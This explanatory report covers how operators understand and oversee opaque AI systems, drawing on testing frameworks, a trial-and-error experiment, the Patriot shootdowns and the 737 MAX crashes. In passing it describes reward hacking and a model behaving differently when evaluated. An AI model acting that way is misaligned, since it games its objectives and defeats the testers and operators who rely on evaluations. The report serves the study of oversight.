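# Operators of opaque AI systems: trust, workload, training and human-system integration testing

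## What is human-system integration, and what makes an AI system opaque to its operator?

Human-system integration (HSI) is the practice of designing, developing and sustaining a system so that people can use it effectively, efficiently and safely. It began as a response to engineering projects that put technology first and relied on training to help people adapt to it. SEBoK's *Human Systems Integration*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, links that approach to equipment that was hard to use and maintain, high staffing and training costs, poorer performance and a higher risk of catastrophic loss. The US Army responded in 1986 with its Manpower and Personnel Integration program (MANPRINT), which made human considerations a standard part of acquiring a system. The rest of the US Department of Defense, other armed forces and civilian agencies later adopted the approach.

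*Human Systems Integration*, from the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), names seven domains: manpower, personnel, training, human factors engineering, habitability (the conditions in which people live and work), health and safety on the job, and force protection and survivability. Screens and controls fall under human factors engineering, so the interface is only one part of the subject. Manpower concerns how many people the system needs, and personnel concerns the aptitudes and experience they must bring. The domains trade off against one another. A program office can save money on a display but then need longer training courses, or cut a crew from three to two and find that neither has time to check the machine's output. Human-system integration also involves procedures and organisation, since someone has to decide who may overrule the system, who answers for the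 result and who tells the crew that the software has changed.

The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system during the task, not its developer, its tester or the commander who orders its use. A radiologist reading scans with diagnostic software is an operator, and so is a programmer who hands work to an AI agent.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, traces aircrews' confidence in their aircraft to extensive testing and long use. With older equipment, these taught crews how hardware and software could fail, what a fault looked like and what to do about it. AI weakens this basis for confidence because neither crews nor testers can easily list the ways it could fail. Opacity here means that the operator cannot learn why the system produced an output or when it will fail. An operator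 may know one without the other. A driver who does not know how anti-lock brakes work, for example, may still know well when they will not help.

### Tools and teammates

Testers need to know whether a person is using a machine as a tool or working with it in something closer to a team. The April 2024 framework for testing human-system integration from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) reserves the term human-machine teaming for cases where the human and the machine pursue the same goal, both affect the situation, and coordinate their actions. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) had already set out these three conditions, and required all of them at once, in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the Pentagon. In their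 account, a tool handles inputs rather than goals, needs direct instruction and completes only the functions that someone has assigned to it. A human and a machine that each search their own section of a conflict zone for survivors share a goal, but they are not yet a team because they do not coordinate.

A radar display meets none of the conditions. It turns echoes into marks on a screen and leaves the sky as it was.

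A basic autopilot is also a tool, although it is harder to classify because it affects the situation by moving the aircraft. It holds the heading and altitude the pilot has entered, even if they lead into a mountainside. Its coordination with the pilot is limited to little more than a warning tone and a disconnect button.

An AI agent, meaning here a language model that plans steps and carries them out through other software, can meet all three conditions. When a programmer gives it a fault to repair, for example, it edits files, runs tests, asks her which of two behaviours she wants, and adjusts its work to her answer. If the same agent runs overnight on a fixed instruction, it coordinates with nobody and the arrangement is closer to delegation, so whether the label applies depends on how the agent is used.

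Of the conditions for teamwork, a shared goal is also the hardest for the operator of an opaque agent to check. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes detecting reward hacking a key task for testers. In reward hacking, a model that learns from rewards finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. An operator may mistake an agent with this fault for a teammate for some time.

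The distinction matters for testing because, as Wojton and colleagues argue, nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its individual members. They imagine a drone that looks for survivors in a collapsed building and alerts a ground robot, which pulls the survivors out and brings them to a human medic. No one gives the medic an order, yet the machines determine which patient arrives next. A tester who measured only the drone's detection rate and the medic's skill would miss this effect. In 2023 the National Academies observed that the Pentagon had so far focused on AI that augments people rather than AI that might serve as a teammate. One expert who briefed their committee proposed thinking of AI as a teammate of a different species, and said the nearest comparison was how people interact with their pets.

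### Where opacity comes from

Different causes of opacity call for different remedies. *How the machine thinks*, an article about spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, distinguishes opacity caused by companies' or states' deliberate secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by machine-learning algorithms themselves and their scale. Distance from the raw evidence and updates that change the system's behaviour also make a system opaque to its operator. A better interface can remove only the distance from the evidence, but for the other causes it can at most show the operator what someone else has found out.

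When people call an AI system a black box, they usually mean that its complexity makes it opaque. The Department of Defense guidebook treats what it calls procedural AI, whose rules people wrote and can read, as ordinary software for testing purposes. It focuses instead on machine learning, in which a model derives its own procedure from a large number of examples. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a large language model may have billions. An analyst can read a coefficient in a simple regression as the effect of one input on the result, but the parameters of a large learned model generally cannot be interpreted this way.

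Sources disagree about how fundamental this opacity is. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats it as a lasting property of the mathematics and says that even a person with full access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training) may not find the causal path to a given output. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that systems built on neural networks are opaque in principle as well as in practice. That may be too strong, since better tools could later make their computations easier to trace. The Department of Defense is more guarded, referring to the opacity of some models and accepting that explanation techniques can sometimes show when and why a system goes wrong. The dispute makes little practical difference to an operator with seconds to decide.

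Transparency is what a system shows of its state, reasoning, uncertainty and intentions, while an explanation is a reason it gives for one output. A designer can build an interface that supplies plenty of both without making the system less complex. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box*, most current techniques produce explanations after the fact, and explanations that suit human readers often obscure the mechanism that produced the output.

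Opacity caused by secrecy is a simpler matter, because somebody does know how the system works. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases in which only the users lack this knowledge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites earlier work on search and financial algorithms, which companies chose to keep secret and which were not too hard to understand. The remedy is contractual and legal, because an interface designer cannot display what the vendor will not release. A buyer can demand, for instance, a model card, a document in which the developers state what kind of model they used, what it is for and where it is known to fall short. An operator without the technical background to use such a document needs training rather than a different screen design.

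*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that even an evaluator who has a model's weights and training logs may be unable to tell how the model will act in deployment if its behaviour changes in response to the evaluation.

Updates make an operator's knowledge of a system outdated. When conditions in the field drift away from the training data, developers usually retrain the model on new data. The National Academies stress that this produces a new version, which someone must evaluate and deploy each time for as long as the system is in service. Some systems also keep learning while in use. An operator who has spent six months learning that a target-recognition aid confuses fuel trucks with missile launchers may hold a belief that is no longer true. An on-screen notice about the new version can list the habits the operator should unlearn only if a tester has compared it with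 the old version.

In the remaining case, the operator never sees the evidence. A target-recognition aid may put a box labeled "tank" on a map without showing the underlying image, and diagnostic software may show a risk score without the scan. The interface causes this problem, and a designer can fix it by placing the image next to the label or by linking a summary to its source passage. The fix works only when the task gives the operator time to examine the evidence and she has the skill to interpret it. Some evidence, such as raw radar returns or the ten thousand steps of a long agent run, is of little use to an unaided person.

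### An aircraft's limits and a model's limits

Knowing why a system produced an output matters less if the operator knows when to distrust it. For that, she needs to know its performance envelope, the range of conditions in which it performs acceptably. Developmental testing takes place during design to find and fix faults, while operational testing puts real users into realistic missions to judge whether the system is fit for use. The Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testing contrasts the performance envelopes of physical machines with those of learned models.

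An aircraft's operating limits can be described by a range of altitudes, a range of cruising speeds and a list of permissible weather. Within those limits, performance mostly changes smoothly and fairly slowly, and engineers know where the exceptions are. For example, an aircraft's behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound, which engineers can calculate in advance. Similarly, researchers know from studies of human conversation that two-way voice links become sharply less usable as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

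In many common kinds of learned model, a small change in input can cause a sudden, large change in output. Performance can become unacceptable at scattered points throughout the range of inputs, not only at its edges, and in most cases no theory predicts where those points will be.

To infer performance between two tested points, a tester needs a limit on how quickly performance can change. Suppose that a sensor's detection rate can change by at most 2 percentage points per kilometre of range, and that tests one kilometre apart both give 95%. No point between them is more than half a kilometre from a test, so the rate cannot fall below 94% anywhere in the gap. In general, if performance changes by at most *L* per unit of distance and tests a distance *d* apart both show at least *p*, then performance between them is at least *p* − *Ld*/2. For a learned model, there is often no known value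 of *L* small enough to be useful, and two good results then guarantee nothing about performance between them. This is why the Department of Defense warns that standard experimental designs, which interpolate between tested points, tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are. It wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to search for the worst case with adversarial methods that use each result to choose the next test.

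The guidebook applies this contrast to many techniques, not all, and notes that mathematical methods can sometimes bound a trained model's worst error. Some limits of a learned model are also easy to state. If the training images contain no snow, an operator can reasonably treat snow as outside the envelope. But she cannot learn from that rule where the model will fail on clear days, and the Department of Defense counts describing those regions of failure concisely to operators among the new difficulties of testing.

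### What goes on at the operator's end

Everyday speech tends to blur the terms that describe the operator's side of this. The operator of the target-recognition aid has a mental model of it, which she uses to predict what it will do. Her boundary awareness is the part of that model that covers where the aid's performance envelope ends. Situation awareness is wider and means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next, including the state of the AI itself. Workload is the mental, physical and time demand of her tasks relative to what she has available.

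Trust is an operator's belief that she can depend on the aid under risk or uncertainty. Reliance is the act of using the aid or accepting its label. She may rely on an aid she distrusts because she has forty more images to review. Her trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with the aid's actual performance across conditions. If the aid does better over open desert than in a town, for example, calibrated trust is higher over desert. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. A tester can look for it by deliberately seeding the test with a wrong label and seeing whether the operator catches it.

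### From approving outputs to setting the task

How much of this knowledge the operator needs, and when, depends on how closely she is involved. She may approve each output before it takes effect, supervise the system as it acts and intervene if needed, or only set the task and receive the result. Choosing among these roles is part of function allocation, which assigns each task, with its authority and responsibility, to a human or a machine. This choice is separate from whether to use AI. The Department of Defense describes autonomy as delegating a task to a machine and AI as one way to carry it out, so a highly opaque model may need the operator's approval for every output, while a simple rule-based device may run alone for weeks.

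Approving each output gives the operator a chance to catch each error, provided that she can judge the output on its merits. To supervise the system, she has to notice that a failure has begun while stopping the system still helps. US policy requires that forces be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves, but an off switch helps only if the operator can tell when to press it. Speed can also undermine supervision. The National Academies note that some AI-enabled machines may work faster than their operators are used to, and a supervisor who cannot keep up has in effect only set the task.

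The CDAO uses the example of a minesweeper to show that the fewer points at which an operator interacts with a system, the more the operator has to understand beforehand. Suppose first that an officer reviews every sonar contact that the software marks as a mine or a rock. If the software keeps mistaking oil drums for mines, she will notice within a day and correct for it, so she doesn't need to know about that weakness in advance.

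Now suppose that she sends an uncrewed minesweeper into a channel and hears nothing until it reports the channel clear. She must know before launch what she would otherwise have picked up from a hundred small decisions. This includes which kinds of seabed the detector works on, what the vessel does with an object it cannot classify, how a strong current affects its coverage, and whether "clear" means that it found no mines or that it searched every square metre. If the detector also fails at scattered points within its normal range, a list of permitted conditions is not enough, and she needs results from tests designed to find those points. A missed mine raises no alarm, so when a ship is waiting to enter the channel, she can judge the report only by what she already knew about the system.

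## What happens when operators cannot predict their system?

The officer waiting for the minesweeper's report can judge it only by her mental model of the system. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of research on teamwork, notes that people use mental models to describe, explain and predict things. An operator can manage with a poor description of the system and no explanation of it, but she needs to predict what it will do so that she can decide whether to accept, check or overrule its output.

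Training gives an operator a first mental model of the system, and experience fills it in. Feedback on whether outputs were right corrects the model, but many jobs don't provide that feedback. Someone who passes two hundred vehicle labels up the chain of command and never hears which were wrong will learn what the target-recognition aid usually puts on the map, but not when to doubt it. Technical knowledge does not make up for missing feedback. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, people played an online game with an AI agent and then answered a survey about it. Those who won more often estimated the agent's abilities better, although skilled players may be better at both playing and judging the agent. The paper proposes that people need to analyse how the agent behaves as well as understand the technology.

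### False models that work and plausible ones that fail

An operator's mental model can be wrong about why a system fails and still help her predict when it will fail. Suppose an operator notices that her target-recognition aid mislabels vehicles at dusk and concludes that the camera is weak in low light. The camera is fine, but the training images contained few long shadows. Her explanation still leads her to check the right labels every evening. On a bright winter morning, however, the shadows are long and she has no reason to expect errors. Whether she should be taught the true cause depends on whether she will ever work in those conditions.

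The CDAO's testing framework describes a hypothetical case in which an operator predicts a system badly because of a reasonable but false belief. The classifier always returns its best guess, but the operator believes that it can answer "I don't know". Suppose that the classifier sorts vehicles into tanks, trucks and buses, and that the camera passes over a combine harvester. The software scores each category, say 0.40 for tank, 0.35 for truck and 0.25 for bus, and displays "tank" because that score is the highest. The operator assumes that the system would have declined to answer if its confidence were low, so she concludes that it has recognized a tank.

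How much this misleads her depends on how many unfamiliar objects appear. Suppose 80 of every 100 vehicles belong to the three categories, and the classifier labels 95% of those correctly. She expects it to label those 80, getting 76 right, and to refuse to label the other 20. Instead it labels all 100, and the 20 extra labels are all wrong. She believes the labels are 95% reliable when only 76% are correct, and nothing on her screen distinguishes the wrong ones.

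Experience may even strengthen the mistake. After weeks without seeing "I don't know" on the display, she could conclude that the classifier has never been unsure. A sentence in her training would correct this, but better accuracy on tanks, trucks and buses would not. A tester could discover the problem before the trial by asking her what the display will show for a harvester.

### Learning where a machine errs

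*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn by trial and error when an AI fails. It defines the AI's error boundary as the division between the inputs the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Formally, the boundary is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and the AI's output *h*(*x*) and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it isn't. The person's mental model is also a function, but it uses *x*′, the features the person can see, which may differ from those the AI uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips his medication when the software has no record of it, and the software may have laboratory trends that she hasn't looked at. Where the two functions disagree, she will either accept a wrong recommendation or override a right one.

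The researchers hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. An AI named Marvin recommended whether each object was defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a button marked "compute", which supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, while computing paid nothing. Because the researchers generated the rule for defects at random, nobody could become good at inspecting the objects. Workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, and they saw the result of every choice.

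With these payoffs, if Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns on average 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. A worker who knew only that Marvin was right three times in four should therefore never accept. To expect to earn anything, she has to find the kinds of object on which Marvin is right more than 80% of the time.

Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else, but one worker took about 45 rounds to become suspicious of all small circles, whatever their colour. She lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. She then accepted its recommendations on small blue circles, lost again, and learned to override those too, but later slipped once more on a red one. Bansal and colleagues call a mental model like her early one overfitted, because it covers fewer cases than the true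 error boundary. A worker can also overgeneralise, for instance by overriding every small object, and so reject good recommendations.

The researchers compared simple and complex boundaries by varying the rule behind Marvin's errors. Under a simple rule, Marvin might fail on objects that were red and square, while a complex rule might add objects that were small and circular. Workers earned more with the simple rule. Their earnings generally fell as the number of visible features rose, since each added feature multiplied the number of rules that could explain an error.

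The researchers then varied how reliably the rule predicted Marvin's errors. In the consistent condition, Marvin was always wrong when an object fitted the rule and always right otherwise. In two further conditions, it was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and always right on the rest. Workers found these conditions harder, but the share who chose correctly rose over time. In the last condition, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not. Workers barely improved, and the share making the best choice stayed near one half.

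That last result should be read with caution. The best policy was still to compute when the object fit the rule and accept otherwise. But with Marvin right 85% of the time on the remaining objects, accepting earned an average of only 20 × 0.85 − 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the consistent condition. Some of the failure to learn may reflect how little there was to gain. The samples were also small, with 25 workers per condition, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed, so the task may be harder than the results suggest.

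Even so, the experiment gives a reason to consider more than accuracy when choosing a model. The same people can get different results from two systems with the same error rate, and Bansal and colleagues argue that a slightly less accurate model with more predictable errors may sometimes be the better choice. They apply the same reasoning to updates. In a companion study, they had found that a more accurate new version can make the human-AI team perform worse if it fails on cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

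Language models differ from the classifier in this experiment, and their errors are probably harder to predict. Marvin's objects had a handful of visible features, while a request to a language model has no fixed list of them. A user who sees the model solve a hard programming problem cannot safely infer that it will solve one that looks easier, so she learns less about the next case from each success than Marvin's inspectors learned from a correct verdict on a large red square. If the model makes errors on both sides of any rule she can think of, her situation resembles the condition in which workers hardly learned at all. This is an inference from a simulated classifier, and direct evidence is scarce. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on mental models in human-AI teams, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

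### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Inspectors lost only 16 cents when they misjudged Marvin, but mistakes with a weapon system can kill people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Crews had good reason to think well of the system, because in the same campaign Patriot units engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

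In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the history of the automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that they had adapted the mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to misidentify targets. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told units not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for an operator to direct each step, so units switched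 to automatic. The Army came away with a confidence in the mode that Hawley considered unwarranted, and he set out his objections in an unpublished paper in 1992.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, describes how a Patriot battery fired on a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when it picked up the aircraft beginning its descent. The battery crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether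 to fire.

The crew most needed to understand the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. Patriot's developers had based these on the many such missiles available around the world, which made them so broad that an aircraft descending towards the battery could satisfy them. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had trained mainly on generic threats, rather than on the weapons Iraq was known to have or on false alarms.

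Much else went wrong. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and no cockpit warning alerted the airmen. The battery could send only an encrypted identification query because it had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted one. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had little view of the wider air traffic. The planners of the return route had not allowed for the areas that Patriot missiles covered. Either a correct mental model of the software or a working transponder might have saved the aircraft.

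The Defense Science Board also criticized the system's design as a poor fit for the war. An automatic protocol and a crew trained to trust it would suit a heavy missile attack. But the 30-day campaign involved nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. If only one flight in about 4,500 had produced a false missile track, crews would have seen as many false missiles as real ones. Nine successful interceptions could teach them little about such a rare error.

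After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave them time for a second look. According to Hawley, this precaution helped to cause the second shootdown, that of an F-18. Electromagnetic interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became ready. The director either did not know that his order would have this effect or had forgotten. There was no ballistic missile near the expected target, and when the interceptor opened its own seeker there, it found the F-18 instead.

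An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army eleven years earlier, and the Board's published summary does not describe the order to the launchers. But both official inquiries support his broader point, since they separately identified training to trust the system as part of the problem.

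Hawley writes that some of the same kinds of incident had already occurred in operational tests after 1991, and the Defense Science Board says the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises. The Army nevertheless assumed that having a crew at the console amounted to human control. The requirement for human control had no clear definition, and in Hawley's experience developers treated it as met if anyone was sitting there. Crews later learned to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

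*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for earlier causes in the way armed forces acquire and develop software. It discusses both the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, and later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Patriot case, the Army had signs of trouble but did not act on them. Boeing tested how pilots reacted to a failure of its new flight-control function, but the simulated failure was simpler than the one that later occurred in flight. After two crashes killed 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined those tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), drawing on the preliminary accident reports and Boeing's safety analysis.

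The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. If either of two sensors showed too high an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

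On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft lifted off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and the first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the altitude. After the pilots retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds. They corrected it, but about five seconds later it moved again, and they corrected it again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS, the software moving the stabilizer, from operating. Once the flaps were retracted again, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, though not fully at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189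 people on board.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same sensor fault on the previous flight. After the stabilizer had moved automatically several times, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. He reconnected the motor, saw the problem return almost immediately, and disconnected it again. The crew trimmed the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. Pilots could therefore handle the failure the way Boeing expected, but even this crew did not do so at the first automatic movement.

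On 7 November 2018 the FAA, which regulates US aviation, issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false sensor reading. It instructed pilots to disconnect the stabilizer motor with the cutout switches and leave it disconnected. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right one. Warnings began, and after the flaps retracted, the stabilizer moved nose-down for nine seconds. The captain only partly corrected this. After a second movement, the pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the nose was still heavy and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two short electric corrections, which suggests that the motor was connected again. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for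 the last time. All 157 people on board died.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended stabilizer movement and counter it with the normal controls. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the force on the column, without needing exceptional skill or strength, and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions. Boeing had put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading behind such a movement, so the pilots did not experience the shaking column or disagreeing instruments. Boeing rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and this rating determined the design's safety requirements.

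The accident pilots had to work out which of several warnings to act on, and the NTSB found that they lacked tools to identify the most effective response. Even a pilot who understood MCAS perfectly would have had to distinguish its effects from those of a bad airspeed reading while the column shook. On all three flights, the pilots responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. The NTSB also acknowledged that system design, training, operation and the pilots' earlier experience had an influence, and did not try to apportion blame.

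Its recommendations applied to more than one aircraft. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found that the processes for determining how people respond to failures needed improvement.

### Do these cases apply to machine learning?

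The Patriot and MCAS accidents may hold lessons for opaque AI, even though both systems followed rules that engineers wrote and could read, rather than behaviour learned from data. Hawley disagrees with enthusiasts for newer automation who doubt that such lessons still apply. He thinks the technology has improved, but the human must still watch for long periods and then intervene at the right moment, which is as difficult as before.

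In Bansal's terms, MCAS had a simple and consistent error boundary. It wrongly pushed the nose down when a sensor read falsely high, the flaps were retracted and the pilots were flying by hand. Marvin's inspectors could learn a rule of that kind, but the pilots were worse placed because they could not directly see that the reading was false and had no series of low-stakes mistakes to learn from. The Patriot crew had the same two disadvantages, as operators of learned models often do. The errors of learned models may also follow no simple rule, so their operators face the same difficulty in predicting them, and it may well be greater.

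The lesson from Boeing's testing mistake also applies to AI systems. Operators who respond well to an isolated fault may respond badly when the same fault sets off five alarms, whether the software was written by programmers or learned from data. The order to the Patriot launchers is relevant to supervising language-model agents, because a person who grants an agent a new permission may likewise trigger an action that she meant only to prepare for.

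These remedies are harder to apply to learned models. The FAA could tell pilots in a few sentences how MCAS would behave after a sensor fault, because it would behave that way every time. The Royal Air Force's inquiry could identify the criteria that were too broad. The developers of a learned model may have no comparable rule to give operators, and retraining the model may change the situations in which it fails.

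Accidents also have limits as evidence about either kind of system. Investigators study the flights that crashed, so their reports give little evidence of how often crews notice a fault and recover. The first Lion Air crew is in the record only because the next flight crashed. Time pressure also differs, since the Patriot crew had a minute, while a programmer reviewing an agent's changes can usually take an afternoon if she suspects a problem.

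## Do operators rely on AI when they should?

Operators can do harm by ignoring a machine that is right, as well as by trusting one too much, as in the Patriot shootdowns. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own wrong judgement. Advice to trust the machine more would have helped the Vincennes crew but made the Patriot crews more dangerous.

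### What trust should track

Trust is a belief held by the operator, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental testers, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) observe that people often confuse the two. They take their definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose definition of trustworthiness comes from information security and concerns whether a system keeps information confidential, intact and available. A target-recognition aid could meet that standard and still mistake fuel trucks for missile launchers, so for an operator, trustworthiness also has to cover how well the aid does its job and in which conditions.

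Raising operators' trust in an AI aid does not improve the aid. If it works better over desert than in towns, operators who trust it more will make better use of it over desert but miss more of its errors in towns. The aim is therefore calibrated trust. The matching aim for behaviour is appropriate reliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as using the AI's advice when it helps and refusing it when it does not.

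Researchers usually observe reliance by asking a person for an answer, showing her the AI's advice and letting her revise. They count how often she switches to the AI's answer when she is choosing between labels, or measure how far she moves towards it when she is estimating a number. If she estimates a range of 10 kilometres, the AI's estimate is 14 and she settles on 12, she has moved half of the way. Both measures show how much she relied on the AI, but to tell whether she should have, researchers have to split the results by whether the advice was right.

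Trust can also involve more than performance. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words related to trust. They found four groups of meanings. Two of these, "reliable" and "capable", make up what they call performance trust, and the other two, "sincere" and "ethical", make up moral trust. People mostly apply the performance terms to machines, but Wood argues that moral trust also matters when a machine helps to choose targets.

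Wood's example is a system that dependably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons to them but never takes account of nearby civilians. Another system strikes less dependably because its designers built in safeguards that restrain it. If a questionnaire rates the unrestrained system 6 out of 7 for performance and 2 for morality, and the restrained one 4 for each, both average 4. A commander who sees only the average cannot tell that they differ on morality, which may decide whether a strike is lawful. Wood adds that trust also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while an army unit fighting a similar army might trust it.

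### When does checking the AI improve accuracy?

Performance trust is easier to test against the facts, because a tester can count errors. Suppose that an aid labels each vehicle as hostile or friendly, and an operator accepts or reverses each label. Let *a* be the share of labels that are correct. She wrongly reverses a share *f* of the correct labels, so the ones that survive her check make up *a*(1 − *f*) of the total. She catches a share *d* of the wrong labels, and since there are only two options, reversing a wrong label always gives the right one. This adds (1 − *a*)*d*. The accuracy of operator and aid together is therefore

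*T* = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

An operator who wrongly reverses 5% of an aid's correct labels and corrects 40% of its wrong ones can lower or raise accuracy, depending on how often the aid is right. If the aid is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 labels she reverses 45 of the 900 correct ones and corrects 40 of the 100 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.895. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, the same rates mean she reverses 30 correct labels and corrects 160 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.73.

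Her check improves accuracy only if she repairs more labels than she spoils, that is, if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*. Rearranged, the condition is

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The operator catches 40% of the aid's errors and wrongly reverses 5% of its correct labels, a ratio of 8. To improve on an aid with 60% accuracy, she needs a ratio above 1.5, and for one with 90% accuracy she needs more than 9. She therefore improves any aid that is right less than 8/9 of the time, or about 89%. At 99% accuracy the required ratio is 99, so an operator who catches 40% of errors must wrongly reverse no more than about one correct label in 250. A software update that makes the aid more accurate can therefore cause an operator's checks to reduce overall accuracy, even if she performs as well as before.

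Her catch rate may also change. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds here, *d* falls as the required ratio rises.

By the same arithmetic, general scepticism is a poor remedy for automation bias. Suppose an operator doubts the aid but cannot tell its right labels from its wrong ones, and reverses a share *r* of all labels at random. Then *d* and *f* both equal *r*, and *T* becomes *a* − *r*(2*a* − 1), which is lower than *a* whenever the aid is right more than half the time. If the aid is 90% accurate, reversing one label in five at random lowers accuracy to 74%. General trust lowers both *d* and *f*. Operators can raise *d* relative to *f* only if they can tell right labels from wrong ones.

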